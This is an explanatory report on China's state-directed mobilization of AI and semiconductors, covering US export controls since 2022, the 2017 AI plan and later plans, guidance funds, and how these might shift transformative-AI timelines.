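# China's State-Directed AI and Semiconductor Mobilization and Its Effect on AI Timelines

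## What is the mobilization, and how could it affect when transformative AI arrives?

State-directed mobilization is the combined use of state plans, capital, subsidies, mandates and talent programs to speed up a chosen technology. China's central and local governments are doing this for AI and for semiconductors, the chips that AI runs on. They want an AI industry that can match the best in the world and a chip supply that no foreign government can cut off. The United States has restricted China's access to the most advanced chips since October 2022, which has made securing that supply much more urgent.

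Transformative AI is AI whose effect on the economy and society is comparable to that of the industrial revolution. A timeline factor is anything that makes it arrive earlier or later than it otherwise would. China's mobilization could be such a factor, because a large state is directing money, electricity and engineers at AI. Whether it is one depends on whether we mean the date transformative AI arrives in China or in the world as a whole, and on how much Chinese companies would have done without the state.

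### The instruments

DiPippo, Sine and Lenain (2026), in *China’s Techno-Industrial Strategy in the Xi Era*, sort Chinese industrial and technology policy under Xi Jinping into five channels (fiscal, financial, real-economy, Party-to-firm and overseas) and 18 instruments. For AI and chips, these matter most:

- Five-year plans and plans for single industries tell ministries, banks and local officials which technologies to favor.
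- Guidance funds are state-sponsored investment funds meant to draw other capital into industries the state has chosen; their committed capital is the money that backers have promised, their paid-in capital the money they have handed over.
- The China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, or Big Fund, is the national chip fund, which the government set up in 2014.
- Targeted bank credit and tax breaks make factories and research cheaper for firms in priority industries.
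- The East Data, West Computing program groups data centers in eight hubs, several of them in the energy-rich interior.
- Compute vouchers are local subsidies that pay part of a company's bill for rented computing.
- Talent programs train and recruit researchers and engineers.
- Purchasing rules steer public buyers toward Chinese products.
- Party organizations inside companies, small state shareholdings ("golden shares") and official titles for promising firms give officials a hold on private business.

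According to DiPippo and colleagues, Beijing intends to reserve upstream, capital-intensive and security-sensitive industries for state-owned enterprises and leave fast-moving fields, including AI, to private firms that it steers. They also find that direct subsidies, tax breaks and government procurement have leveled off or fallen since about 2022, while officials rely more on mandates. This makes the cost of the mobilization hard to estimate, because when officials order a company to buy a slower domestic chip, the company bears the loss and no budget records it.

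### What a frontier AI effort needs

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in the world at a given time. To train one, a developer passes enormous amounts of text, code and images through a network of numerical parameters and adjusts the parameters until the network's predictions improve. Training the model and then running it for users both require compute, the processing power that specialized chips supply. These chips sit in data centers that need a great deal of electricity. Researchers design the model and look for ways to get more out of the same hardware, and investors have to pay for all this well before most of the revenue comes in. Developers can partly make up for a shortage of one input with another. Better methods reduce the compute they need, and cheap power makes inefficient chips tolerable. Some developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters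 anyone can download and run.

An AI chip is a package of several pieces of silicon. The logic die does the arithmetic. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked memory placed beside the logic die, supplies it with data quickly. If the memory is too slow, the logic die sits idle. Advanced packaging joins the two closely enough for them to work as one device.

The logic die's process node is the generation of manufacturing technology used to make it, named in nanometers. A smaller number means denser transistors, and so more arithmetic from the same area and power. Manufacturers print the patterns using lithography, which projects light through a mask onto a silicon wafer. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines print finer patterns than the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, but China cannot buy them. A factory with only DUV machines can still reach fairly small nodes by exposing the same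 layer several times, but each pass adds cost and another chance of error. Errors lower the yield, which is the share of manufactured chips that work. A factory with a 40% yield needs twice as many wafers as one with an 80% yield to ship the same number of chips.

Because chips differ so much, analysts often count them in H100-equivalents (H100e), which measure a chip's peak processing speed relative to Nvidia's H100. A chip half as fast counts as 0.5 H100e. The unit leaves out memory and software, so two clusters with the same H100e total can perform quite differently.

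Some of these parts have very few suppliers. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures concentration at each layer of the supply chain with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of the suppliers' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and dividing 10,000 by a market's score gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. Use of frontier models scores about 1,150, the equivalent of nearly nine firms. HBM, which three firms make, scores 4,174. Advanced packaging scores 8,100 because one firm does close to 90% of it, and leading-edge lithography scores 10,000. Akimitsu adds that a price rise in one of these inputs barely changes the cost of the finished product, because the input is a small part of that cost. The greater danger is losing the input altogether, which partly explains why Washington withholds chips and tools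 from China instead of simply taxing them.

China also has a supply bottleneck it can exploit. It produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, a metal used in chips, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026).

### The export controls since October 2022

Export controls are rules by which the United States and its allies restrict sales of advanced chips, memory and chipmaking tools to China. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and administers the US rules. Sellers must apply for a license, and for the most sensitive goods BIS applies a presumption of denial, which in practice is close to a ban. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the controls as expanding "in fits and starts" since 2022, and the table shows the same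 pattern.

| Date | Measure | What it denied China |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First broad controls on chips for AI | The most advanced AI chips, chipmaking equipment and related technical support |
| November 2023 | Tighter chip limits | Chips built to pass the 2022 limits, such as Nvidia's H800; unlicensed sales to Chinese-headquartered firms anywhere in the world |
| December 2024 | Memory and tool controls | HBM sold on its own, and more kinds of chipmaking tools |
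| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule | On paper, unlicensed chip purchases through almost any country, and the weights of advanced closed models; BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule |
| April 2025 | Halt to sales of Nvidia's H20 | The H20, a weaker chip for the Chinese market, for three months |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for H200-class chips | Nothing new: a relaxation that kept faster chips out of reach |
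| 19 November 2026 | Remote-access rule, the latest in force | Large-scale use of restricted chips in foreign data centers without a license |

In much of the early history, the United States limited which chips could be sold to China and Nvidia designed chips to fit under the limits. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) argue in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* that the 2022 controls marked a decisive shift because they targeted the computing behind frontier AI. Nvidia designed the H800 to comply with those controls, and the Chinese company DeepSeek used H800s for its V3 and R1 models. After the US Bureau of Industry and Security tightened the limits, Nvidia offered the H20. The Trump administration stopped H20 sales to China in April 2025 and let them resume three months later (Becher, 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*).

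The AI Diffusion Rule went much further. It required licenses worldwide for advanced chips and placed controls on the weights of closed models, with compliance due from 15 May 2025 (Hogan Lovells, *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*, 2025). When the Trump administration stopped enforcing the rule that month, exporters could no longer be sure which older requirements still applied. The license requirement for foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies did still apply. *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026) dates that requirement to 17 November 2023, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) told exporters in guidance of 31 May 2026 to keep seeking those licenses.

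In January 2026 the administration loosened the controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200, AMD's MI325X and weaker chips, when the buyer is in China or Macau. Two ceilings define the class. Total processing performance (TPP), a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation, must stay below 21,000, and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. An H200 has a TPP of about 15,800. The seller must also certify that:

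- shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed 50% of those to customers in the United States;
- the exports will delay no American order and divert no factory capacity from American customers;
- an independent laboratory in the United States will test the chips before they leave;
- the buyer will screen its own remote users.

Few chips seem to have shipped under this rule. By 11 May 2026, BIS had approved 879,868 chips for companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell, according to a congressional report summarized in ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). But in July a Commerce Department official, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that H200 exports to China had so far been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI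 chips* (2026). In November Nvidia said that it had stopped shipping the H200 there, despite holding approvals.

The newest rule deals with rented computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over a network is not an export, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy an advanced Nvidia chip could therefore rent time on one in Malaysia. BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the change is meant to stop companies from getting around the limits on physical shipments in this way.

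Since 19 November 2026, suppliers have needed a license to ship covered chips anywhere in the world if they know the chips will go into a data center that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP in total to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. That threshold equals roughly 760 H100s, far fewer than frontier training requires. According to Morrison Foerster, linked data centers count as one, and operators that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a license. Shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now need licenses too, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States. The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that the rule exempts systems used by online retailers and social media companies. It is not yet clear how broadly Chinese firms with both kinds of business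 can interpret that exemption.

The rule took effect on the day Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. Neither government changed course on chips in the following days. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 20 November that the proper restrictions were in place and that no more were needed on older Nvidia chips. China's Commerce Ministry called the new rule a breach of the two leaders' understandings and warned of countermeasures. But on 24 November the ministry extended the suspension of its own ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, which it had imposed in December 2024 in response to earlier chip controls. The Straits Times quotes a researcher at the ministry saying that action is still possible.

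### Three questions that people run together

Commentary on China and AI timelines often conflates three questions: when China will reach a given level of AI capability, when anyone in the world will first reach it, and how much the Chinese state affects either date.

A little notation keeps them apart. Let C be the date at which a Chinese developer first reaches the capability, and R the date at which someone outside China does. The world's date, W, is whichever comes first:

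W = min(C, R)

Let C be the date when China develops transformative AI, and R the date when anyone outside China first does. Subscript 1 marks the actual world, with the mobilization, and subscript 0 marks an imagined world without it. The mobilization brings China's date forward by C₀ − C₁ and the world's date forward by min(C₀, R₀) − min(C₁, R₁). If China trails in both worlds, the world's date moves forward by R₀ − R₁, which doesn't depend on China's own gain.

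Suppose, for example, that an American company would reach the capability in 2030 whatever China does, and that state support moves China's date from 2033 to 2031. The mobilization would then cut China's lag from three years to one, which would matter enormously to both governments, but the world's date would still be 2030. The world's date changes only if China gets there first or the Chinese effort changes R.

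The part due to the state is the hardest to estimate, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the mobilization. Chinese progress alone is poor evidence of the state's effect. DeepSeek, for example, is a private company that trained its best-known models on American-designed chips. American policy is also a cause, separate from Beijing's programs and the companies' own ambitions. Jin and colleagues measured how often developers "forked" software projects related to language models, meaning they copied them to build on them. Around major US policy events, weekly forks rose by 0.143 per project for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for those associated with the United States. Jin and colleagues consider this consistent with a turn to open AI under outside pressure. But Beijing was promoting open-source software over the same years, and companies had commercial reasons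 to publish their models, so the timing doesn't show how much each of the three causes contributed.

### Four ways to move the world's date

The Chinese effort could change W through four channels, one of which works through C and the rest through R.

1. A Chinese developer could arrive first. State support would then set the world's date directly, provided that it had moved C ahead of R.
2. Chinese progress could put pressure on US competitors. American companies and officials who fear losing a lead may spend more, release sooner or loosen precautions, and so reach the capability at a different date than they would have alone.
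3. Chinese developers could publish models and methods that others use. An open-weight model or a paper on cheaper training is available to a laboratory in California as readily as to one in Hangzhou.
4. Chinese factories could add to the world's supply of chips. China cannot yet meet its own demand for advanced ones, but each chip that it makes at home could free a foreign chip for another buyer, and in time it could export its own.

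## What did the 2017 AI plan promise, and what followed it?

On 20 July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. The plan contains China's best-known AI goal, which is to become the world's primary AI innovation center by 2030. The State Council attached dates and figures to its goals, so we can compare them with what happened.

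### Goals and tasks

DigiChina's *China’s ‘New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan’* (2017), a full English translation, gives goals for three deadlines.

| | By 2020 | By 2025 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level reached | Technology and applications in step with the world's advanced level | Major breakthroughs in basic theory; some technologies and applications lead the world | Theory, technology and applications all at a world-leading level |
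| Role in the economy | An important new source of growth | The main driving force of industrial upgrading | Wide use in production, daily life, government and defense |
| Core AI industry | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan |
| Related industries | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan |
| Rules | First ethical norms and regulations in some areas | A first system of AI laws, and the ability to assess safety | A more complete system of laws and norms |

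A trillion yuan was worth about $158 billion in early 2018. The core industry would have to grow by 20 to 22% a year to get from each target to the next, an unremarkable rate for a young technology sector.

The 2017 plan called for researchers to improve basic theory and for universities to open AI institutes and admit more graduate students. Companies and local governments were to bring AI into factories, farms, hospitals and policing. Civilian laboratories and the armed forces were to share results. The State Council also wanted better networks, more supercomputing and a large new AI research program, supported by existing national projects on chips and software.

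Some of the plan's technical choices look odd now. Its eight fields of theory include swarm intelligence, brain-inspired computing and quantum computing, and its entry on language covers text mining, semantic comprehension and human-machine interaction. It does not mention large language models, which now define the frontier. Few people foresaw them in mid-2017, but their absence matters when judging what the plan caused, because the planners wanted China to lead in AI without knowing which method would bring its companies closest to doing so.

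A coordinating group on science reform and, below it, the Ministry of Science and Technology were responsible for carrying out the plan. *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (Triolo and Goodrich, 2018) describes what the ministries set up in the first seven months. The science ministry ran an implementation office with 15 other agencies, and three military organizations had seats in it. An advisory committee had 22 members from academia and government and five from companies. The National Development and Reform Commission, the powerful planning agency, set up an industry alliance of more than 200 companies. By February 2018, Shanghai, Guangdong, Jiangsu and several other localities had published their own AI policies, which mostly repeated the national themes and added what each locality considered its strengths.

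### A signal more than a budget

The State Council gave no total cost for the plan, but told officials to use existing funds and draw in private capital. In *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), Rogier Creemers contrasts the plan with the American Moon landing, which had one clear objective. He compares the plan to a Santa's list and thinks some passages are there only to keep rival ministries happy. But he warns against dismissing it, since drafting such a plan uses up political capital and officials then commit resources to it.

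The plan showed what the leadership wanted. Officials learned which projects their superiors would welcome, and investors learned that AI companies could expect favorable treatment and public-sector customers. Both groups could act on this without a specific allocation in the central budget.

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology made the signal more specific. In December 2017 it issued an action plan for 2018–2020, with targets that engineers could recognize. According to DigiChina's *Chinese Government Outlines AI Ambitions Through 2020* (2018), the ministry wanted by 2020:

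- a data-center chip for neural networks that performs 128 trillion 16-bit operations per second, with more than a trillion for each watt of power;
- 96% average accuracy in recognizing spoken Chinese;
- face recognition that detects over 97% of faces in complex moving scenes and identifies over 90% correctly;
- over 85% accuracy in translation between Chinese and English;
- smart televisions in over 90% of the market.

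The list showed chip designers what kind of product officials would favor and mayors what a successful local AI industry was supposed to make. Most of the funding would have to come from outside the ministry. It was to come from existing industrial and science funds, and the ministry encouraged local governments to invest more.

Local governments responded with varying seriousness. A high-tech zone in Wuhan set up a fund of 200 million yuan a year, about $32 million, for recruitment and innovation. Beijing announced an AI park in an outlying district, apparently without major resources, and Triolo and Goodrich doubted that companies would leave the city's existing technology district for it. They also noted that earlier national drives for the internet of things in 2008 and big data in 2013 seemed to fade. According to Rhodium Group's *China’s Next-Generation Industrial Policy*, the central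 government now supports so many industries that it risks diluting the effect of its signals.

### What happened to the 2020 and 2025 goals

China probably missed the main goal for 2020. Its companies were already among the world's best in speech and image recognition, as the State Council had claimed in the 2017 plan, but they were far behind in chips. Triolo and Goodrich found in early 2018 that the big Chinese technology companies ran their AI on foreign chips, and that the only Chinese graphics processor maker funded by the national chip fund was at least ten years behind. Chinese officials don't seem to have thought they had caught up by 2020. In MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026), the researcher Meicen Sun recalls that science policymakers five years earlier still saw themselves as catching up and mainly hoped not to fall too far behind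 the United States.

China met the plan's 2025 goal of leading the world in some AI technologies and applications, at least in open-weight models, though the word "some" made the goal easy to meet. The government's own summary of the year, in Xinhua Daily Media Group's *一项项硬指标、一件件暖心事，绘就开局之年美好画卷*, credits Chinese models with leading the global open-source ecosystem. Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) counts seven Chinese models among the top 28 on one index in March 2026, more than any country except the United States.

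The economic goal fared worse. The plan called for AI to be the main driving force of industrial upgrading by 2025. In August 2025, the State Council set a goal of making the "intelligent economy" an important source of growth by 2030, which is close to what it had promised for 2020. Officials would be unlikely to set that goal if they thought AI was already the main driving force.

On rules, China roughly did what it planned. It has systems for registering algorithms and assessing their security, though no comprehensive AI law.

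The industry-size targets are among the hardest to check because the State Council did not define the core AI industry precisely. Five months later, the industry ministry was still asking for a system of AI industry statistics to be set up. A phone maker with a voice assistant could count in full, in part or not at all. Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026), the city's AI plan for 2026–2030, sets a target of over 250 billion yuan in "core industries of the intelligent economy" by 2030. That is a quarter of the 2017 target for the whole country, so either the national target was low or the category has broadened.

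Other goals are too vague to score. The State Council called for "major breakthroughs" in basic theory but named no result that would count as one. The headline goal for 2030 is also vague, because which country is the primary innovation center could depend on whether one measures papers, patents, revenue or the best model. Even the industry ministry's percentages are less exact than they look. The ministry named no standard test, and a speech recognizer that scores 96% on clear recordings may do much worse on a noisy street.

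### Who deserves the credit?

Even where China met a goal, the plan may not have been the reason. Chinese internet companies were investing heavily in AI well before July 2017, and the number of venture deals was already rising early that year. Triolo and Goodrich rank the internet companies as the main cause of the boom, because they had discovered that AI could make use of their enormous amounts of data. Next come foreign-educated founders with promising technology, then a wave of newer entrepreneurs, and finally spin-offs from state research institutes. Triolo and Goodrich also thought that companies together very likely spent more on AI research than the government, which published no total. Alibaba alone had announced a $15 billion research program with a heavy focus on AI.

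The government also often adopted projects already under way. In November 2017 the science ministry named four companies to an AI "national team" and assigned each a field it was already working in: Baidu self-driving vehicles, Alibaba smart cities, Tencent medical imaging and iFlytek speech. None was assigned language models, though Alibaba has since become one of China's leading developers of them.

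This doesn't rule out an effect from the state. Its earlier research programs had paid for work on some of the underlying technologies, and the chip designer Cambricon came out of the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences. Simply comparing the years before and after 2017 would leave out these earlier contributions, and would also attribute to the plan growth that would have happened anyway. Friendly policy also helped attract private investors, so the state was partly responsible for some private spending. The plan most plausibly reinforced a private boom and steered some of it, but its effect on the pace of research could have been anywhere from slight to substantial.

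### AI Plus turns to adoption

By 2025 Chinese companies had capable models, and the State Council turned to getting people to use them. It had announced the AI Plus initiative in 2024 and issued detailed instructions on 26 August 2025. *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025), a translation of the instructions by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, covers six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The instructions also address the supply of data, computing and talent, and they encourage open-source development much more strongly than one might expect from a government worried about foreign rivals.

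The new targets, set in the State Council's *国务院关于深入实施“人工智能+”行动的意见* (2025), are for AI use. The Chinese text calls for the adoption rate of "new-generation intelligent terminals, agents and other applications" to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, and for China to enter a new stage of intelligent economy and society by 2035. The Star's *China’s five-year plan emphasises ‘orderly’ AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026) describes the 2030 target as integrating AI into 90% of the economy, which goes well beyond the State Council's wording. Officials count AI-equipped smartphones and computers among the new terminals, so people replacing their old phones as usual could bring China much of the way to the adoption targets.

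As in 2017, national agencies and local governments followed the central government's initiative with plans of their own. Eight national agencies wrote a manufacturing plan that calls for three to five general-purpose models to be in deep use in the sector, according to CSET. Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市推动“人工智能+”行动方案* (2025), the city's plan for carrying out the initiative, sets targets of 70% adoption by 2026, a year before the national deadline, and 80% by 2027. Because adoption is poorly defined, a city can easily promise more than the central government does.

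### The Five-Year Plan for 2026–2030

In March 2026 the national legislature approved the 15th Five-Year Plan, which guides policy across the whole economy. In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a collection of comments by specialists, Martin Chorzempa counts 52 mentions of AI in the plan, up from six in the 2021 plan. In the same collection, Paul Triolo calls AI the organizing logic of a broad industrial transformation.

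EUCLERA's translation of the *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)* shows that planners care about the supply of chips and computing as well as adoption. They want "unconventional measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips and five other fields in which China depends on foreigners. They call for high-performance AI chips and the software to run them, government purchases of computing services, and feasibility studies of ultra-large computing clusters. In AI Plus, the State Council had already called for breakthroughs in AI chips, supporting software and ultra-large clusters. The planners also want developers to explore "pathways towards general AI". They want total spending on research and development to grow by more than 7% a year, a target China could meet even if growth slowed moderately from 9.1% in 2025.

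The plan also has a table of 20 main indicators, none of which measures AI. The closest is the share of GDP that comes from core digital industries, which is to rise from 10.5% to 12.5%. Some indicators are binding, including those for grain, energy, schooling and forest cover, so officials are obliged to meet them. Those for innovation are "anticipatory", which means officials are expected but not obliged to meet them.

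The planners mention AI constantly but promise few results, which may be why Caixin finds the tone on AI "remarkably subdued" even though others find AI everywhere. They also want computing centers built in an "orderly" way, after local governments rushed to build them.

### The new whole-nation system

Chinese leaders call their way of organizing such efforts the "new whole-nation system". Under the old system, which produced China's atomic bomb, the state chose a goal, owned the laboratories and assigned the people. The state still chooses the goals in the new system but relies on companies for much of the work. It funds research, builds computing centers and sets standards, while firms such as Alibaba and ByteDance are supposed to turn the results into products at scale.

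The Five-Year Plan describes several of the methods. National laboratories lead large state projects. Officials can put a problem out to open competition, set several teams to work on it in parallel, or pay only after someone succeeds. Companies that lead state projects are to get more freedom to choose their technology and partners and to divide the money. Ben Murphy, one of the specialists in DigiChina's collection, sees this as an admission that too many Chinese discoveries are made in state universities and institutes that have no reason to sell anything, and that the previous plan's call for companies to take the lead did not fix this.

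The Party leadership chooses the goals. Xi Jinping presents his priorities in study sessions of the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body of about two dozen people, and devoted sessions to AI in October 2018 and April 2025. In March 2023 the Party created a Central Science and Technology Commission to direct national science policy and made the science ministry its working office. The same reform abolished the coordinating group in charge of the 2017 plan. These changes moved authority over technology from the government toward the Party, although companies still employed most of the engineers.

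### Does Beijing want general intelligence or wide use?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks. Several American companies say they are trying to build it, but observers disagree about whether China's leadership is too. The answer affects timelines because a state racing for AGI would put its scarce chips into training ever larger models, while a state that wanted wide use of AI would use more of them to run existing models.

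In *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, Johnson (2025) argues that Beijing wants both and believes each helps the other. He finds in the 2017 plan a reference to "general artificial intelligence" models and the aim of AI with a strong ability to generalize. He then cites local policies that followed. The city of Beijing and two national ministries backed a new Institute for General Artificial Intelligence in 2020, and in 2023 the city published measures for developing AGI. Anhui province adopted a three-year plan, and in April 2025 Shanghai invited proposals in five branches of AGI research. That same month, Xi told the Politburo that China should seize the initiative in AI. Johnson reads the AI Plus targets for agents and intelligent devices as the next step.

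Those who think Beijing mainly wants AI to be widely used point to the same national documents. All the numerical AI Plus targets concern adoption. According to the German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push*, the new Five-Year Plan puts practical deployment ahead of an exclusive focus on the frontier. Johanna Costigan, in DigiChina's collection, notes that the government's 2026 work report does not mention AGI and that the Five-Year Plan refers only to exploring pathways toward it. She infers that officials consider AGI worth researching but don't want to stake the country's future on it.

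Part of the disagreement is about translation. The Chinese term, 通用人工智能, can mean "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI", which sounds much less dramatic. In the 2017 phrase that Johnson quotes, "general" could describe the intelligence or the mathematical models. DigiChina's translators applied it to the models and wrote "common AI data models". Generalization is no clearer as evidence, since every machine-learning researcher wants a system that works on examples it has not seen. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the new plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI, which would be hard to reconcile with Johnson's reading of the 2017 text.

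Johnson's case is stronger for the years since 2020. Local governments have endorsed AGI research and put some money into it, and the institute in Beijing has national backing. Costigan passes over a second reference in the Five-Year Plan, where planners call for a "brain-inspired general intelligence system" under brain science. But this suggests a different approach from that of American companies. Beijing's officials are funding several routes to general intelligence, including robots that learn from the physical world and systems modeled on the brain. Nothing in these documents commits the state to reaching AGI by any date.

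On balance, the documents support the view that wide use of AI is the main goal and AGI a serious but secondary one. They are weaker evidence of what the leadership would do if AGI seemed close. A decision to build one of the ultra-large clusters now under study and reserve it for training a single model would be more informative than another plan.

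## How does state money reach AI companies?

Much of the state's investment in young AI companies passes through guidance funds, which buy shares instead of giving grants. Officials usually leave the choice of companies to professional fund managers.

### One yuan's route to a startup

On 26 December 2025 the finance ministry and the National Development and Reform Commission launched a national venture capital guidance fund. The central government is contributing 100 billion yuan (about $14 billion), and officials hope other investors will add 900 billion yuan. Officials often give the hoped-for total of 1 trillion yuan as the fund's size, as a science ministry official did in Xinhua's *China ramps up financial support for tech innovation* (2026).

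Money from the finance ministry goes first to a national company, which invests it in three regional funds. These cover the area around Beijing, the Yangtze River Delta around Shanghai, and the Greater Bay Area around Hong Kong. According to China Daily's *Venture capital guidance funds projected to empower tech innovation firms get green light* (2025), the funds' managers are CICC Capital, SDIC Unity Capital and Shenzhen Capital Group, all state-backed. Local governments, state-owned enterprises, banks and insurers can also invest in the regional funds.

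The regional fund then invests in a sub-fund, typically run by a private venture capital firm, and the sub-fund buys shares in a startup. *State VC fund primed to back future sectors* (Ouyang, 2025) gives the main rules for sub-funds: a regional fund may not be the largest investor, at least 70% of the capital must go into seed-stage and early-stage companies, and the average sub-fund size may not exceed 1 billion yuan. The program favors companies valued at under 500 million yuan and caps each investment at 50 million yuan, according to Caixin's *China Launches $14 Billion State Fund to Back Strategic Tech Industries* (2025).

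China Daily puts the size of the three regional funds at over 50 billion yuan each, while Ouyang gives the same figure for all three together. China Daily's figure seems more likely, because Wang's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* puts each fund's registered capital at roughly 30 to 47 billion yuan.

If each regional fund reaches 50 billion yuan, the central government's 100 billion will have grown to 150 billion. If the sub-funds then hold 1 trillion in total, 15% of it will come from the regional funds. A startup that raises 50 million yuan from a sub-fund would get 5 million from the central government, 2.5 million from the regional fund's other investors and 42.5 million from the sub-fund's other investors. However, officials have announced only a little over 600 sub-funds, which would hold about 600 billion yuan if they averaged 1 billion each. To reach 1 trillion, officials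 would need many more sub-funds or would have to count money that others invest alongside them.

The other investors may also be state-owned. Officials call the money they hope to attract "social capital". According to a translator's note to the fund rules issued by the General Office of the State Council (2025), the term covers any money from outside government budgets, including investment by state-owned enterprises and state banks. If China Mobile or a state insurer joins a sub-fund, officials can count its money as capital the central government has attracted.

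### What each investor asks for

The national fund appears to offer patient capital. *China Launches CNY1 Trillion Venture Capital Guidance Fund to Back Hard Technology* (Zhu, 2025) reports that the fund has ten years to invest and another ten to sell its stakes, and that the finance ministry promises to judge it on policy results and compliance rather than on the profit from one project or one year. Wang, who interviewed investors and startup employees in China, argues that this patience disappears as the money makes its way to companies.

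Local officials change posts every three to five years and want visible results from their investments before the next promotion review. They often require companies that take the money to put some of it back into the local economy, a reinvestment condition known as *fantou* (返投). A startup may then open an office or a production line in the investor's area, even if its engineers and customers are elsewhere.

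The private managers of sub-funds also face pressure to recover their money quickly, because Chinese venture funds have shorter lives than Western ones and it has become harder to sell shares through a stock-market listing. Most managers therefore use redemption clauses, which require the company to buy back the investor's shares with interest if it misses a target, such as a listing date or a revenue figure. Wang finds these clauses in more than 80% of Chinese venture and private-equity deals. In about two-thirds of cases, the founder is also personally liable.

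If a startup accepts 50 million yuan at 8% simple interest and fails to list within five years as promised, it owes 70 million yuan, probably at a time when it has little cash. Guidance from China's highest court has added to the pressure by requiring investors to use a buyback right within six months of its being triggered. Some investors have pursued founders' personal assets and had those who could not pay put on a national blacklist of debtors. These terms make an equity investment resemble a loan, and they suit a company with a product nearly ready for sale much better than one that may need years of failed experiments. Wang estimates that a 20-year horizon at the top often becomes a demand for returns within three to five years.

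Beijing has tried to fix some of this. In its January 2025 rules, the General Office of the State Council forbade governments to set up funds to attract investment to their area, and told evaluators to tolerate normal losses. County governments now need higher-level approval for new funds. But the office only encouraged governments to reduce or drop reinvestment ratios. It also warned against too many layers of funds, but the central government launched a three-layer fund less than a year later.

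### Promised and paid-in money

The largest figure for guidance funds is 7.7 trillion yuan (about $1.1 trillion), which the research firm Zero2IPO calculated for the end of 2024. Wang points out that this figure counts committed capital, measured by the amount each of 2,178 funds had registered. It also includes partnerships that build infrastructure. Without them, there were 2,023 funds with 6.44 trillion yuan committed, against a target of 10.39 trillion. The funds' paid-in capital could be lower than the committed amount, and the money they had invested in companies could be lower still.

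According to Wang, nearly a quarter of guidance fund capital between 2000 and 2023 went to AI-related firms, a category that can include much more than developers of frontier models.

The National AI Industry Investment Fund, which deals only with AI, is much smaller, with 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion). The industry and finance ministries oversaw its creation in January 2025. In *New AI fund in China to pour US$8 billion into early-stage projects*, Cao describes it as a joint venture between the Big Fund and Guozhi Investment, a state-backed company in Shanghai that manages it. Its managers can invest in computing, algorithms, data and applications, and they have singled out "embodied AI", which mostly means robots. Some of its capital comes from the third phase of the Big Fund, so adding the two funds' sizes would count that money twice.

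A fund manager whose fee is a percentage of committed capital earns more by announcing a larger fund, even if investors have not paid in the money they promised. The General Office of the State Council now wants new funds to base the fee on paid-in capital or on money invested.

### Why foreign and private investors withdrew

State investors now dominate Chinese venture capital, but foreign firms such as IDG and Goldman Sachs helped finance the country's first generation of internet companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu. Deals involving foreign investors made up 54.8% of the value of Chinese venture investment in 2018. By 2023 the share was roughly 20%, according to Wang.

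The US and Chinese governments both drove foreign investors away. As relations worsened, a dispute over audits put Chinese companies at risk of removal from American stock exchanges under US law, closing the route many foreign investors had expected to use to sell their shares. In August 2023 President Biden ordered limits on American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum technology. The order didn't take effect until January 2025, but by then many investment firms had split off their Chinese businesses or left. The share of Chinese venture fundraising that went to funds that raise money in dollars fell from nearly 14% in 2021 to barely 1% by early 2025.

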